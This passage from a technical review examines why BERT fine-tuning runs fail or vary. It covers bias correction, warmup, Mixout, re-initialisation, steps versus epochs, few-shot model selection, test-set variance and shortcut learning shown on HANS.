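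Forgetting also happens in successful runs, and in failed runs it is confined to the top layers. Mosbach and colleagues note that catastrophic forgetting normally means a new skill has displaced an old one, whereas the failed runs had learned nothing new. They conclude that the failed optimisation causes the forgetting. In failed runs, only the top layers still receive large gradients, so they keep changing but the model never learns the task.

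The causation might run the other way. Perhaps the first oversized updates wreck the top layers, and the damage then blocks the signal to the lower ones. The layer-replacement test can't rule this out, because it is used only on finished models.

In an experiment designed for another purpose, Zhang and colleagues replaced the top one to six of BERT's 24 layers with random weights before fine-tuning. They did the same to the small layer that prepares the text vector for the classification head. This erased everything those layers had learned in pretraining, yet the average score rose on every dataset and the spread shrank on most of them. Stable fine-tuning evidently does not depend on what the top layers know from pretraining. Oversized updates could still cause failures by leaving those layers in a state worse than random.

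### The remedies and their numbers

Mosbach and colleagues recommend a peak learning rate of 0.00002, bias correction, and 20 epochs of training instead of three. The table gives average development scores over repeated runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, uncorrected | 50.9 (4.5) | 84.0 (3.9) | 45.6 (25.6) |
| Mixout | 65.3 (7.9) | 87.8 (3.8) | 51.9 (20.9) |
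| Bias correction and 20 epochs | 67.3 (2.7) | 90.3 (0.8) | 62.1 (1.8) |

On CoLA, the standard deviation fell from 25.6 to 1.8. The best run's score rose only from 64.6 to 65.3, so almost all of the gain came from eliminating bad runs. On RTE, the standard deviation understates the improvement, because the standard recipe's scores were nearly all bad and so had a fairly small spread. They averaged 50.9%, below the 52.7% from always giving the same answer, which means that most of the runs must have failed.

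The comparison with Mixout is not quite fair. The averages and best scores in that row exactly match those Lee and colleagues published for one variant, so they presumably come from the original runs, which lasted three epochs and used the uncorrected optimiser. Other Mixout variants did better on CoLA, averaging up to 58.7.

The recommended recipe changes two things at once, so Mosbach and colleagues also trained 450 models on RTE with different combinations of learning rate, number of epochs and bias correction. With three epochs, leaving out bias correction clearly hurt results. Bias correction also allowed higher learning rates to work. Combining it with more epochs gave the best results.

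The two changes have partly the same effect. Twenty epochs on RTE take 3,120 steps, so warmup lasts 312 steps instead of 47. At the end of warmup, the uncorrected updates are then 1.9 times too large instead of 4.6. This fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that enough extra training can make up for a missing correction.

Longer training also helps when the optimiser already uses bias correction. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on random subsets of 1,000 examples, where three epochs take only 96 steps. They compared this with runs of 200 to 3,200 steps, both with and without re-initialised top layers. The table gives average test scores and standard deviations over 20 seeds, all with bias correction.

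| 1,000 examples from | 3 epochs | Longer | 3 epochs, top layers re-initialised | Longer, top layers re-initialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 52.2 ± 4.2 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 68.8 ± 0.5 |
| MRPC | 80.5 ± 3.3 | 83.8 ± 2.1 | 84.6 ± 1.6 | 86.0 ± 1.2 |
| QQP | 74.0 ± 2.7 | 77.4 ± 0.8 | 77.2 ± 0.7 | 77.6 ± 0.6 |
| SST-2 | 89.7 ± 1.5 | 90.9 ± 0.5 | 90.8 ± 0.4 | 91.2 ± 0.5 |
| CoLA | 45.9 ± 1.6 | 48.8 ± 1.4 | 47.6 ± 1.8 | 48.4 ± 2.1 |

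The first column shows that bias correction alone is not enough when training is this short. On MRPC, the average F1 was 80.5, slightly below the 81.2 from always giving the same answer. On MNLI, training for longer added 15 points, and re-initialising the top layers added almost as much.

Combining re-initialisation with longer training usually added little to using either alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the top layers are so specialised for guessing hidden words that the model needs many steps to undo this before it can learn the new task. Re-initialised models did reach a low training loss sooner, and their top layers moved less from where they started. The best number of layers to re-initialise varied between datasets, and on some, re-initialising too many lowered scores. Both remedies made a smaller difference on the full datasets. Longer training raised the RTE average from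 69.5 to 72.3 but slightly lowered the MRPC and CoLA averages.

(The comparison slightly favours the remedies. Zhang and colleagues chose the number of steps and the number of re-initialised layers by their validation scores, whereas the three-epoch baseline had nothing to tune.)

### Older remedies with a corrected optimiser

Mixout was the best-known remedy before 2020. At every step, it resets each part of the network to its pretrained weights with probability p. Lee and colleagues used values of p from 0.7 to 0.9, so most of the network was in its pretrained state at any moment. They prove that, under certain conditions, the average loss of the mixed network is at least

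L(w) + (c/2) · p/(1 − p) · ‖w − w_pre‖²,

where L(w) is the ordinary loss with weights w, w_pre stands for the pretrained weights, and c measures how strongly the loss curves upwards. Mixout thus acts like a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The penalty grows with p, since p/(1 − p) is 2.3 at p = 0.7 and 9 at p = 0.9. The proof assumes that the loss has a single valley, which is not true of BERT, as Mosbach and colleagues' maps show. It therefore explains the idea behind Mixout but doesn't guarantee that it works.

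Mixout did work with the uncorrected optimiser, almost entirely by preventing failed runs. Lee and colleagues ran 20 restarts per method, and with p = 0.7 the number of failed runs on CoLA fell from seven to one. The average score rose from 38.8 to 57.4, while the best score fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.1. On SST-2, where training was already stable, the average was 93.4 without Mixout and 93.5 with Mixout and a mild extra penalty of the same kind.

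If so, Mixout should become nearly useless once a better optimiser prevents the failures, and Zhang and colleagues found that it did. In the table, the uncorrected averages come from Lee and colleagues, with whichever strength of Mixout did best, and the corrected ones come from Zhang and colleagues. The two groups tested on different examples, so only the gain from Mixout within each pair of columns is meaningful.

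| | Uncorrected, standard | Uncorrected, Mixout | Corrected, standard | Corrected, Mixout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 83.4 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| STS-B | 82.4 | 89.6 | 89.0 | 89.2 |

Gains of six or seven points had shrunk to almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues also retested a simpler penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, which Lee and colleagues had found helpful on most tasks. With the corrected optimiser, the penalty had no noticeable effect, and the RTE average was 69.6 with it and 69.5 without. Lower learning rates for the lower layers helped on some datasets but not consistently.

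With the corrected optimiser, only prior training on a related task kept a large benefit. Zhang and colleagues found that prior training on MNLI still raised the average RTE score from 69.5 to 81.8, far more than any other remedy, though the standard deviation fell only from 2.5 to 1.7. In the experiments of Phang and colleagues, prior training had also reduced the number of failed runs on STS-B with 5,000 examples from two to none.

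Most of that benefit probably comes from what the model has already learned about the task, not from greater stability. MNLI has 393,000 labelled examples of nearly the same task as RTE, so a model trained on it first has already learned much of what RTE requires. Prior training can do harm when the tasks have less in common. In Phang and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 examples, training on MNLI first raised the best RTE score from 69.0 to 82.7 but lowered the best CoLA score from 54.0 to 44.0.

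Bias correction didn't make every model stable. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned several newer models with it, using the settings each model's developers recommended. RoBERTa-large averaged 78.2 on RTE with a standard deviation of 12.1. Re-initialising its top layers reduced the standard deviation to 1.4. ELECTRA-large, another relative of BERT, had a standard deviation of 20.4 on CoLA, about what two failed runs out of 20 would produce. Re-initialisation made no difference there.

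### Warmup and early training since 2020

Recent research on early training mostly concerns pretraining, where runs are much longer. Laing and Orvieto even recommend removing bias correction from Adam. They pretrained a model with 160 million weights at a range of learning rates, with and without the correction. With warmup, the best result was the same either way. With a constant learning rate and the usual β settings, removing the correction made the results worse. They conclude that the correction is a crude form of warmup, which proper warmup makes redundant.

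This is compatible with the findings on BERT. Leaving out the correction is much like raising the learning rate early in training, and someone who tries many learning rates can pick a lower one. People fine-tuning BERT mostly used one of a few recommended rates, and their runs ended before the effect faded. Even with warmup, Laing and Orvieto found that uncorrected training at the usual settings was more sensitive to the choice of learning rate. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) also finds that the difference fades as pretraining goes on. It reports that the starting values of the two averages matter more than the correction. If they start at the first gradient and its square instead of at zero, the first update has the right size without the correction.

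*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) considers plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, a simple case that shows why large early steps do so much harm. In a direction where the bowl has curvature h, a step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining excess loss by (1 − ηh)². The loss shrinks if ηh is below 2 and grows if it is above 2. If the steps become 4.6 times too large, every direction where ηh was above 0.43 becomes unstable. Adam is more complicated, but this case shows how a moderate error in step size can turn learning into divergence.

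They also measured the shortest warmup with which small Llama-style models could train successfully. It was longer for higher peak learning rates, larger models and smaller batches. The effect of model size may help explain why BERT-large sometimes failed and the smaller BERT did not.

Another explanation is that warmup steers training towards regions where the loss curves less sharply, which makes larger steps safe. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) calls this warmup's main effect. It reports that pretraining was unstable when warmup took up 1% to 5% of the steps, and that results were smoother at 10%. *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* (2026) derives a schedule of warmup followed by decay from a proof that training converges, assuming the curvature changes in a certain way as the loss falls. In its experiments, this automatic warmup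 did at least as well as the best hand-tuned schedule.

Fine-tuning can still fail without warmup. In *A Better Start* (2026), Chen, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller version of RoBERTa for ten epochs with a peak learning rate of 0.0001, five times the standard rate for BERT. Without warmup, the model trained with Adam scored 50.5% on QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?), 35.5% on MNLI and 0 on CoLA, about what a model would score by always giving the same answer. With warmup, it scored 90.2%, 84.4% and 55.8. QNLI has more than 100,000 training examples and MNLI nearly 400,000, so a large training set does not prevent failure when the first steps are too big.

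Chen and colleagues also tried RAdam, an optimiser with a built-in correction meant to replace warmup. It scored 49.5% on QNLI. Their own method, which adjusts the learning rate according to how sensitive the loss is to it, raised the score to 91.8%.

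## How the number of examples changes the training run itself

Many BERT runs failed because they took too few steps, and the number of steps normally depends on the number of examples. A shot-count curve therefore usually shows the effect of longer training as well as more data. Depending on the experimental setup, it may also reflect a different batch size or learning-rate schedule, or a better choice of settings.

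### Steps, epochs and batches

The number of steps in a run is

steps = epochs × ⌈n / batch size⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up, because leftover examples form a smaller final batch. If the batch size and number of epochs stay the same, doubling n roughly doubles the number of steps. But people often change the batch size as well, for instance because they tune it separately for each training set. Training on 64 examples in batches of 4 for ten epochs takes 10 × 16 = 160 steps. Training on 128 examples in batches of 32 for ten epochs takes 10 × 4 = 40. There are twice as many examples but only a quarter as many steps, so if the score drops, the extra examples may have nothing to do with it.

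Changing the number of graphics processors can unintentionally change the batch size, because each processor handles its own small batch and the program combines them into one update. *EmbGen* (2026), which fine-tunes a model on generated questions and answers, puts 4 examples on each of 8 processors, for an effective batch of 32. With one processor and the same setting, the batch would be 4, and an epoch would take eight times as many steps.

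Warmup and decay each take up a fixed fraction of the run, so their lengths change with the total number of steps. With warmup over the first tenth of the steps, the 160-step run reaches its peak learning rate at step 16 and the 40-step run at step 4. The learning rates of all the steps add up to about half the peak rate times the number of steps. With a peak of 0.00002, that is 0.0016 for the longer run and 0.0004 for the shorter one. Since Adam seldom moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, these sums roughly limit how far any weight can move from its pretrained value, and the shorter run's limit is a quarter of the longer run's regardless of the data.

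Whether learning-rate decay helps depends on how far the weights need to move during training. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared a decaying learning rate with a constant one, using LoRA on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B and 5,000 examples. A constant rate allows about twice as much total movement. At a rate of 0.0001, too low for this setup, the constant rate gave a slightly lower validation loss in all six comparisons. At the well-tuned rate of 0.001, decay gave the lower loss in all six. At 0.003, the constant-rate runs ended with a loss 1.7 to 5.0 higher than they had reached earlier in training.

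### A last batch of one

A training set of 64 examples makes four full batches of 16. A 65th example adds a fifth batch of only one example. Over ten epochs, this raises the number of updates from 40 to 50, and a fifth of them depend on a single example each. Training programs usually average the loss within a batch, so the leftover example has 16 times its normal weight in that epoch. Some programs drop an incomplete batch instead, which leaves up to 15 examples unused in each epoch.

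Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) found in *LCDB 1.1* that small last batches can put false peaks in learning curves. They built a database of curves for many classifiers on tabular data, with closely spaced training-set sizes, nested samples and 25 repeats at each size. On some datasets, the error rate of a small neural network rose to a peak and then fell as the training set grew. These peaks occurred at the same training-set sizes on different datasets, which suggested that the data were not the cause. They traced the peaks to sizes at which the last batch held one or very few examples, which kept the network from converging properly. Rescaling every input column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 helped the network converge, and the share of its curves with a peak fell from 8.3% to zero on 72 carefully selected datasets.

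More repeats would not have removed these peaks, because every repeat at a given size has the same small last batch. Expected error really does rise at those sizes under that training procedure, but the content of the extra examples is not the cause.

Yan and colleagues did not test language models, which may be less vulnerable to a small last batch because they rescale their internal values at every layer and because a decaying learning rate shrinks the last updates of a run to almost nothing. But small last batches account for a larger share of the updates in a few-shot run. With 33 examples and batches of 16, one update in three depends on a single example.

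### The same number of steps on fewer examples

Mosbach and colleagues tested whether small datasets cause instability or merely shorten training. They drew 1,000 random examples from each of MRPC, CoLA and QNLI and fine-tuned BERT-large with 25 seeds in each of two ways. One set of runs lasted the usual three epochs. The other lasted for as many steps as three epochs on the full dataset. The dataset sizes and the batch size of 16 give these numbers:

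| Dataset | Steps, 3 epochs on 1,000 examples | Steps, 3 epochs on the full dataset | Passes through the 1,000 examples when steps match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 189 | 690 | 11 |
| CoLA | 189 | 1,605 | 25 |
| QNLI | 189 | 19,641 | 312 |

With three epochs of training, many more runs failed on 1,000 examples than on the full datasets. When the runs on 1,000 examples continued for as many steps as the full-data runs, none failed on MRPC or QNLI and one failed on CoLA, about the same as with the full data. Their average scores were still lower, as expected for models that had seen fewer distinct examples.

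Mosbach and colleagues published exact figures for a fourth dataset, SciTail, which asks whether a sentence supports an answer to a science question:

| Training | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset (23,600 examples), 3 epochs | 95.1 | 0.4 | 96.0 |
| 1,000 examples, 3 epochs | 69.8 | 17.9 | 89.4 |
| 1,000 examples, 71 epochs | 87.5 | 0.9 | 89.1 |

Longer training raised the average by almost 18 points but did not improve the best run. An even split between runs near 52% and runs near 87% would give roughly the figures in the middle row, so the extra steps seem to have helped mainly by preventing failed runs.

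Mosbach and colleagues conclude from these results that dataset size in itself is "orthogonal" to stability and that the number of steps matters instead. The evidence is good for failed runs on 1,000 examples. These runs used the optimiser without bias correction, but longer training also helped Zhang and colleagues' runs, which used the correction.

The claim is too broad. On SciTail, the standard deviation with matched steps was still more than twice that with the full dataset. With 25 runs each, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. The experiment also used only one sample of 1,000 examples per dataset, so it couldn't measure how much the choice of examples matters.

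They also did not test training sets of around 16 examples. With 16 examples and a batch size of 16, each epoch would be a single step, so matching MRPC's 690 steps would take 690 epochs. The data order would hardly matter, because every batch would contain the same examples. The model could probably memorize the 16 labels, but many different rules fit 16 labels, and the experiment provides no evidence that runs with different seeds would learn similar ones.

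### Fixed epochs or fixed steps

Fixing the number of steps makes something else vary, namely how often the model sees each example. With batches of 16, the two designs compare as follows:

| Training examples | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, if every run has 10 epochs | 10 | 40 | 160 | 640 |
| Passes, if every run has 500 steps | 500 | 125 | 31 | 8 |

Whether the number of epochs or the number of steps is held fixed can reverse the direction of the curve. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Olmo3-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The samples were nested, the batch size was one, and each fine-tuning run started from scratch with its own warmup and decay. Accuracy is the average over two mathematics competitions and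 a set of graduate-level science questions. Training on 400 examples for 16 epochs, or 6,400 steps, gave 26.1%. With 1,600 examples, accuracy rose to 35.5% if the number of epochs stayed at 16, but fell to 22.1% if the number of steps stayed at 6,400. With 6,400 examples and one epoch, also 6,400 steps, accuracy was 10.6%.

At a fixed number of steps, each new example replaces a repetition of an old one. The new examples did no harm in themselves, but here the repetitions helped more. This is partly because models trained with less repetition often fail to finish long written answers, a problem that doesn't affect a classifier that outputs one label. In a related experiment on more general data, models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers before reaching the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs.

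Training repeatedly on the same examples doesn't always help. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned models on four companies' own tasks and found that validation loss rose after about two epochs. Further passes didn't improve the answers and weakened the models' general ability to follow instructions. Adding new examples lowered the loss, but training beyond about two epochs was still not worthwhile.

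Kopiczko and colleagues also saw validation loss rise with repetition, but accuracy on the reasoning tests rose too. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have been a mistake for their model, though it would have made sense for the models O'Neill and colleagues trained. Fixing the number of epochs or the number of steps therefore affects the shape of a shot-count curve. The alternative is to choose the training length separately for each number of examples, which requires labelled examples for evaluation.

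### Choosing a model with very few labels

Early stopping means saving copies of the model (checkpoints) during training and keeping the one that does best on the development set. With few labels, the choice of checkpoint is noisy, as is the choice of learning rate and other settings. If a model's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on m examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m), which is 10 percentage points for p = 0.8 and m = 16. Suppose one setting has a true accuracy of 80% and another 75%, and their mistakes are independent. Someone who picks the setting with the higher score on 16 examples, tossing a coin to break ties, will pick the worse one about 37% of the time.

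Comparing more checkpoints makes it more likely that the best one scored well by luck. In *FewNLU*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) varied how often the training program evaluated the model. On RTE, the standard deviation across these settings was 3.0 points for the development score but only 0.5 for the test score. They suspect that evaluating more often finds checkpoints that happen to suit the small development set, and that this advantage mostly disappears on new examples.

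Many early few-shot papers avoided the problem by tuning on large development sets, which someone with only 32 labels doesn't have. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, every decision has to rest on the few labelled examples themselves. They tested two ways of doing this:

- Cross-validation divides the examples into equal parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and averages over all the choices of that part.
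- Minimum description length also tests on each part in turn, but trains only on the parts before it, so it rewards methods that learn quickly.

For fine-tuning, they used ADAPET, which phrases each task as a text with a gap and trains a large ALBERT model to judge possible answers. Each training set had 32 examples. They had to choose when to stop training (after 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 steps) and what share of words to hide in an additional training task (four options), which gave 16 combinations. They compared these using cross-validation with eight parts, so each trial trained on 28 examples and tested on 4. They then retrained on all 32 examples with the winning combination. They did this for four training sets on each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE.

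| How the combination was chosen | Average over eight tasks | RTE (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the 16 | 69.4 | 63.2 (4.0) |
| Average of the 16 | 73.9 | 70.8 (2.5) |
| Minimum description length | 73.4 | 70.4 (8.5) |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 | 68.7 (7.0) |
| Best of the 16, by large development set | 77.2 | 76.7 (1.8) |

Both methods did slightly worse than the average result of picking a combination at random. The best combination's lead is somewhat inflated, because it was chosen and scored on the same development set. Choosing by cross-validation also added to the instability on RTE, where scores varied far more between training sets than when the combination was chosen on the large development set. A preliminary analysis suggested that reliably beating a random choice would take several thousand examples.

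Perez and colleagues found similar results when choosing the wording of a prompt without fine-tuning. They tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on factual questions, with five examples and about 12 candidate wordings per type of fact. Choosing by either method closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average wording and the best one. About a quarter of the time, the chosen wording was roughly 13 points worse than average. For the models up to 6.7 billion parameters, using as many as 40 examples did not consistently improve the results.

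Zheng and colleagues had more success with another way of splitting the data, which they call Multi-Splits. It divides the labelled examples at random into two halves, trains on one, tests on the other, and averages the results over several such splits. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, with PET, the method that ADAPET extends, and searched over learning rates, numbers of steps, evaluation frequencies and prompt wordings on seven SuperGLUE tasks. They then compared how the settings ranked on the development examples with how they ranked on a large test set, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. All three methods in the table used four splits.

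| Method | Training / development examples per split, 64 labels | Rank correlation, 64 labels | Test score, 64 labels | Rank correlation, 32 labels | Test score, 32 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Splits | 32 / 32 | 0.72 | 79.0 | 0.57 | 73.6 |
| Cross-validation | 48 / 16 | 0.44 | 78.7 | 0.31 | 74.6 |
| Minimum description length | 32 to 56 / 8 | 0.37 | 77.0 | 0.24 | 69.8 |

Multi-Splits ranked the settings most accurately with both numbers of labels, apparently because it uses more examples for development. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are the same with 32 labels, but cross-validation had the higher test score in that case. A likely reason is that the test scores come from the models trained on the splits, and cross-validation trained on 24 examples per split while Multi-Splits trained on 16. With so few labels, choosing better settings may not make up for training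 on fewer examples.

Zheng and colleagues tried leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one example at a time, on three tasks, and it did badly on all of them. On RTE, its test score was 63.9, compared with 79.4 for Multi-Splits. They attribute this to the randomness of judging by a single example. That would explain a rank correlation near zero, but not the −0.80 they found on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the settings that looked best tended to be the worst.

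These results are more encouraging than those of Perez and colleagues, probably because the settings differed more. On RTE, PET's test score varied with a standard deviation of 10 points across prompt wordings, and even a small development set can detect differences that large. Changing the batch size from 8 to 64 while limiting the number of steps changed the score by only 1.1 points. Few-shot selection can't reliably find the best stopping point, though it can rule out a terrible prompt.

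More careful selection changed some published results. Zheng and colleagues retested earlier methods on ALBERT, with 32 examples for training and another 32 for development. On COPA, a cause-and-effect task, PET's score fell from the published 95.0 to 81.8. ADAPET had scored higher than P-tuning in the published results, 89 to 87, but scored lower in the retest, 81.8 to 85.3. On WiC, though, most of the methods scored slightly higher than published.

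Selection also affects the shape of a shot-count curve. If the development set is a fixed share of the labelled examples, it grows with n, so the curve rises partly because the experimenter is choosing better. Some curves also hide declines. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* replaces any score that is lower than one from a smaller training set with that higher score, on the grounds that a user could train on fewer examples. But a user with ten development examples often couldn't tell that the score had dropped.

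Perez and colleagues recommend counting every label that influenced any decision as part of the training data. By that rule, a model trained on 32 examples and tuned on 500 others should be plotted at n = 532 on the curve.

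## Why runs that fit the training data equally well score differently

Runs that learn their training examples perfectly still score differently on new ones. One reason is that many decision rules fit a small training set, so runs with the same training loss can learn different rules. Another is that a small test set measures each run's accuracy imprecisely, so equally good runs can get different scores.

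### Four examples, two rules

Suppose an RTE training set consists of these four invented examples:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Follows? |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse thanked the driver after the crash. | The nurse thanked the driver. | Yes |
| The bridge collapsed on Monday. | The bridge collapsed. | Yes |
| The nurse thanked the driver. | The patient went home. | No |
| The bridge collapsed on Monday. | The mayor resigned. | No |

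The correct rule is to answer yes if the second sentence must be true whenever the first one is. A shortcut is to answer yes if every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Both rules get all four examples right, but they disagree on new ones:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Correct rule | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse thanked the driver. | The driver thanked the nurse. | No | Yes |
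| The bridge collapsed. | The bridge fell down. | Yes | No |

Either rule can bring the training loss close to zero. The gradients are then also close to zero, so further training does little to move the model from one rule to the other. Which rule the model learns depends on the seed and on the pretrained weights, which make some rules easier to learn. It also depends on the choice of examples, since a training example with the nurse and the driver swapped would have ruled out the shortcut.

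The survey by Pecher and colleagues calls this problem under-specification. This explanation and the ones based on forgetting and vanishing gradients can both be right, although the survey describes them as rivals. A failed run, which never fits its training data, needs a different explanation from a run that fits the data but does badly on new examples.

### The 450 RTE models

Mosbach and colleagues plotted development accuracy against final training loss for 450 RTE models, covering 18 combinations of settings with 25 seeds each. Among models with almost no training loss, accuracy still varied noticeably. Accuracy did not fall even when the loss was as low as 0.00001, so training for too long was not the problem. They concluded that the variance remaining after successful optimisation comes from differences in generalisation.

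The plot doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, because the settings vary too. The 25 runs with the recommended recipe differ only in their seed, and their accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. But the RTE development set has only 277 examples, so 2.7 points is seven or eight answers, and some of that variation could be luck.

### Luck in the test set

Keller Jordan argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that most of the variation in accuracy between ordinary training runs is luck with the particular test examples. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.4%, and some runs exceeded 95%. To check whether the higher-scoring runs were really better, Jordan split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average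 on the other.

The explanation is that each run gets a different selection of the borderline examples right. Suppose a run gets example i wrong with probability εᵢ, and its errors on different examples are independent. The variance of the error rate on n test examples is then

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

If the measured variance is larger than this, errors tend to occur together, which means that some runs are worse than others. Jordan uses the excess to estimate how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited test set. For the image classifier, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test set is about 0.03 points.

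For two-class tasks, Jordan derives a simpler approximation of the variance, error rate/(2n), which requires only the average error rate. It assumes that if a share q of runs predict yes for each example in a group, then a share q of those examples really are yes. The average error rate on the group is then 2q(1 − q), twice the variance per example, q(1 − q).

With RTE's error rate of 32.7% and 277 examples, this gives a standard deviation of 2.4 points, close to the observed 2.7. But the assumption doesn't hold for fine-tuned models, which share many of their mistakes because they start from the same pretrained weights. If it held, two runs would disagree on as many examples as one run gets wrong. In Du and Nguyen's experiments, BERT runs on RTE disagreed on only 13.8% of examples.

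Replacing the error rate with the disagreement rate fixes this. Two runs disagree on a two-class example with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), so the variance due to independent errors is disagreement/(2n). For RTE this gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points instead of 2.4, which leaves about 2.2 points of real differences between runs (2.7² − 1.6² ≈ 2.2²). This estimate is rough because the disagreement rate comes from another group's runs, and because the 2.7 was measured on only 25 seeds, so the true value could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.8. Still, it supports Mosbach and colleagues' conclusion better than the simple approximation does.

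Jordan also fine-tuned both sizes of BERT on MRPC, 1,000 times each:

| | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimate for an unlimited test set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

For BERT-base, picking the seeds that did best on the validation set barely helped. The top 15% scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set. For BERT-large, the differences between seeds were real, and Jordan treats it as an exception caused by unstable training. Its accuracy could vary by more than 15 points, which suggests that some runs failed or nearly failed. The figure of 2.08 is therefore a poor guide to how much successful runs differ.

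### A hundred BERTs on a challenge set

Jordan's other exception is a test set that differs systematically from the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had already found such a case in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on MNLI, changing only the head's starting weights and the data order. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. On average, two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples.

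They then tested the same models on HANS, a challenge set built from sentence templates to catch models that use shortcuts such as word overlap. The table gives results for pairs where every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the first does not imply the second. The example sentences are invented but follow the same patterns.

| First sentence → second sentence | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
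|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse helped the driver. → The driver helped the nurse. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The nurse by the driver saw the guests. → The guests saw the driver. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The guests saw the nurse who the driver helped. → The nurse saw the driver. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The guests saw the nurse and the driver. → The nurse saw the driver. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The nurse was helped by the driver. → The nurse helped the driver. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

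Models that performed similarly on MNLI had learned quite different rules. The last row is an exception, since nearly every run misclassified the passive sentences. Where the pretrained model is strongly biased towards one rule, all the runs learn it, even if it is wrong.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many equally attractive minima, so small differences in the starting weights or data order decide which one a run reaches. Later research on the same 100 models, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. Models that did well on the word-overlap pairs lie in a separate valley of the loss from those that did badly. Both valleys have low training loss, unlike the one that trapped the failed runs on RTE.

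Luck explains little of the spread on HANS. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) split the variance across ten seeds in the same way as Jordan. On MNLI, BERT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, and independent errors alone would have produced 0.18. On HANS, the standard deviation was 1.51 points, and independent errors alone would have produced only 0.10. A larger test set of the same kind would therefore not have made the HANS scores more stable.

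HANS exaggerates how much these differences matter in ordinary use because its examples come from templates, so a small change in a model's rule can flip hundreds of answers at once. Ordinary text contains fewer such sentences, and they vary more. But the differences are real, and a standard development set does little to reveal them. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on MNLI during training was only weakly correlated with accuracy on many of the challenge sets.

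### Shortcuts learned from a few examples

All of these MNLI models were trained on 393,000 examples. More rules fit the data when there are only a handful of examples. Chen, Zheng and colleagues studied what models learn from so few examples in *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning* (2022). They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on small fractions of several datasets and averaged the results over five runs. To find out which words the models relied on, they estimated each word's contribution to a prediction by adding it to random subsets of the other words.

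Before fine-tuning, BERT classified almost every film review as positive. Training on nine reviews raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 60.3%, but it identified negative reviews mostly from common words that have nothing to do with sentiment. With about 100 reviews, accuracy reached 84.7% and words like "bad", "worst" and "great" became important, but "and" and the full stop were still among the ten words and symbols most associated with positive predictions.

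After training on about 550 SNLI examples, BERT scored 69.1% on SNLI but only 38.3% on MNLI, which has the same three-way task but different sentences. Guessing would get about a third right on MNLI. With about 5,500 SNLI examples, BERT scored 80.3% on SNLI and 58.8% on MNLI. Much of what the model first learned evidently applied only to SNLI.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were using word overlap to recognise when one sentence follows from another. Their evidence is indirect, because they scored words one at a time, whereas overlap is a relation between two sentences. They also averaged over runs, so they show that few-shot models learn shortcuts, but not that different seeds lead to different ones.

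### Fine-tuning against in-context learning

These results might suggest that fine-tuning itself encourages shortcuts. Several researchers had argued that in-context learning, which puts labelled examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, works better on unfamiliar data, but they had compared huge prompted models with much smaller fine-tuned ones. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on the same seven OPT text-generating models, which range from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. For fine-tuning, they drew ten training sets each of 2, 16, 32, 64 and 128 examples. They trained the models to answer "Yes" or "No" instead of adding a new classification head.

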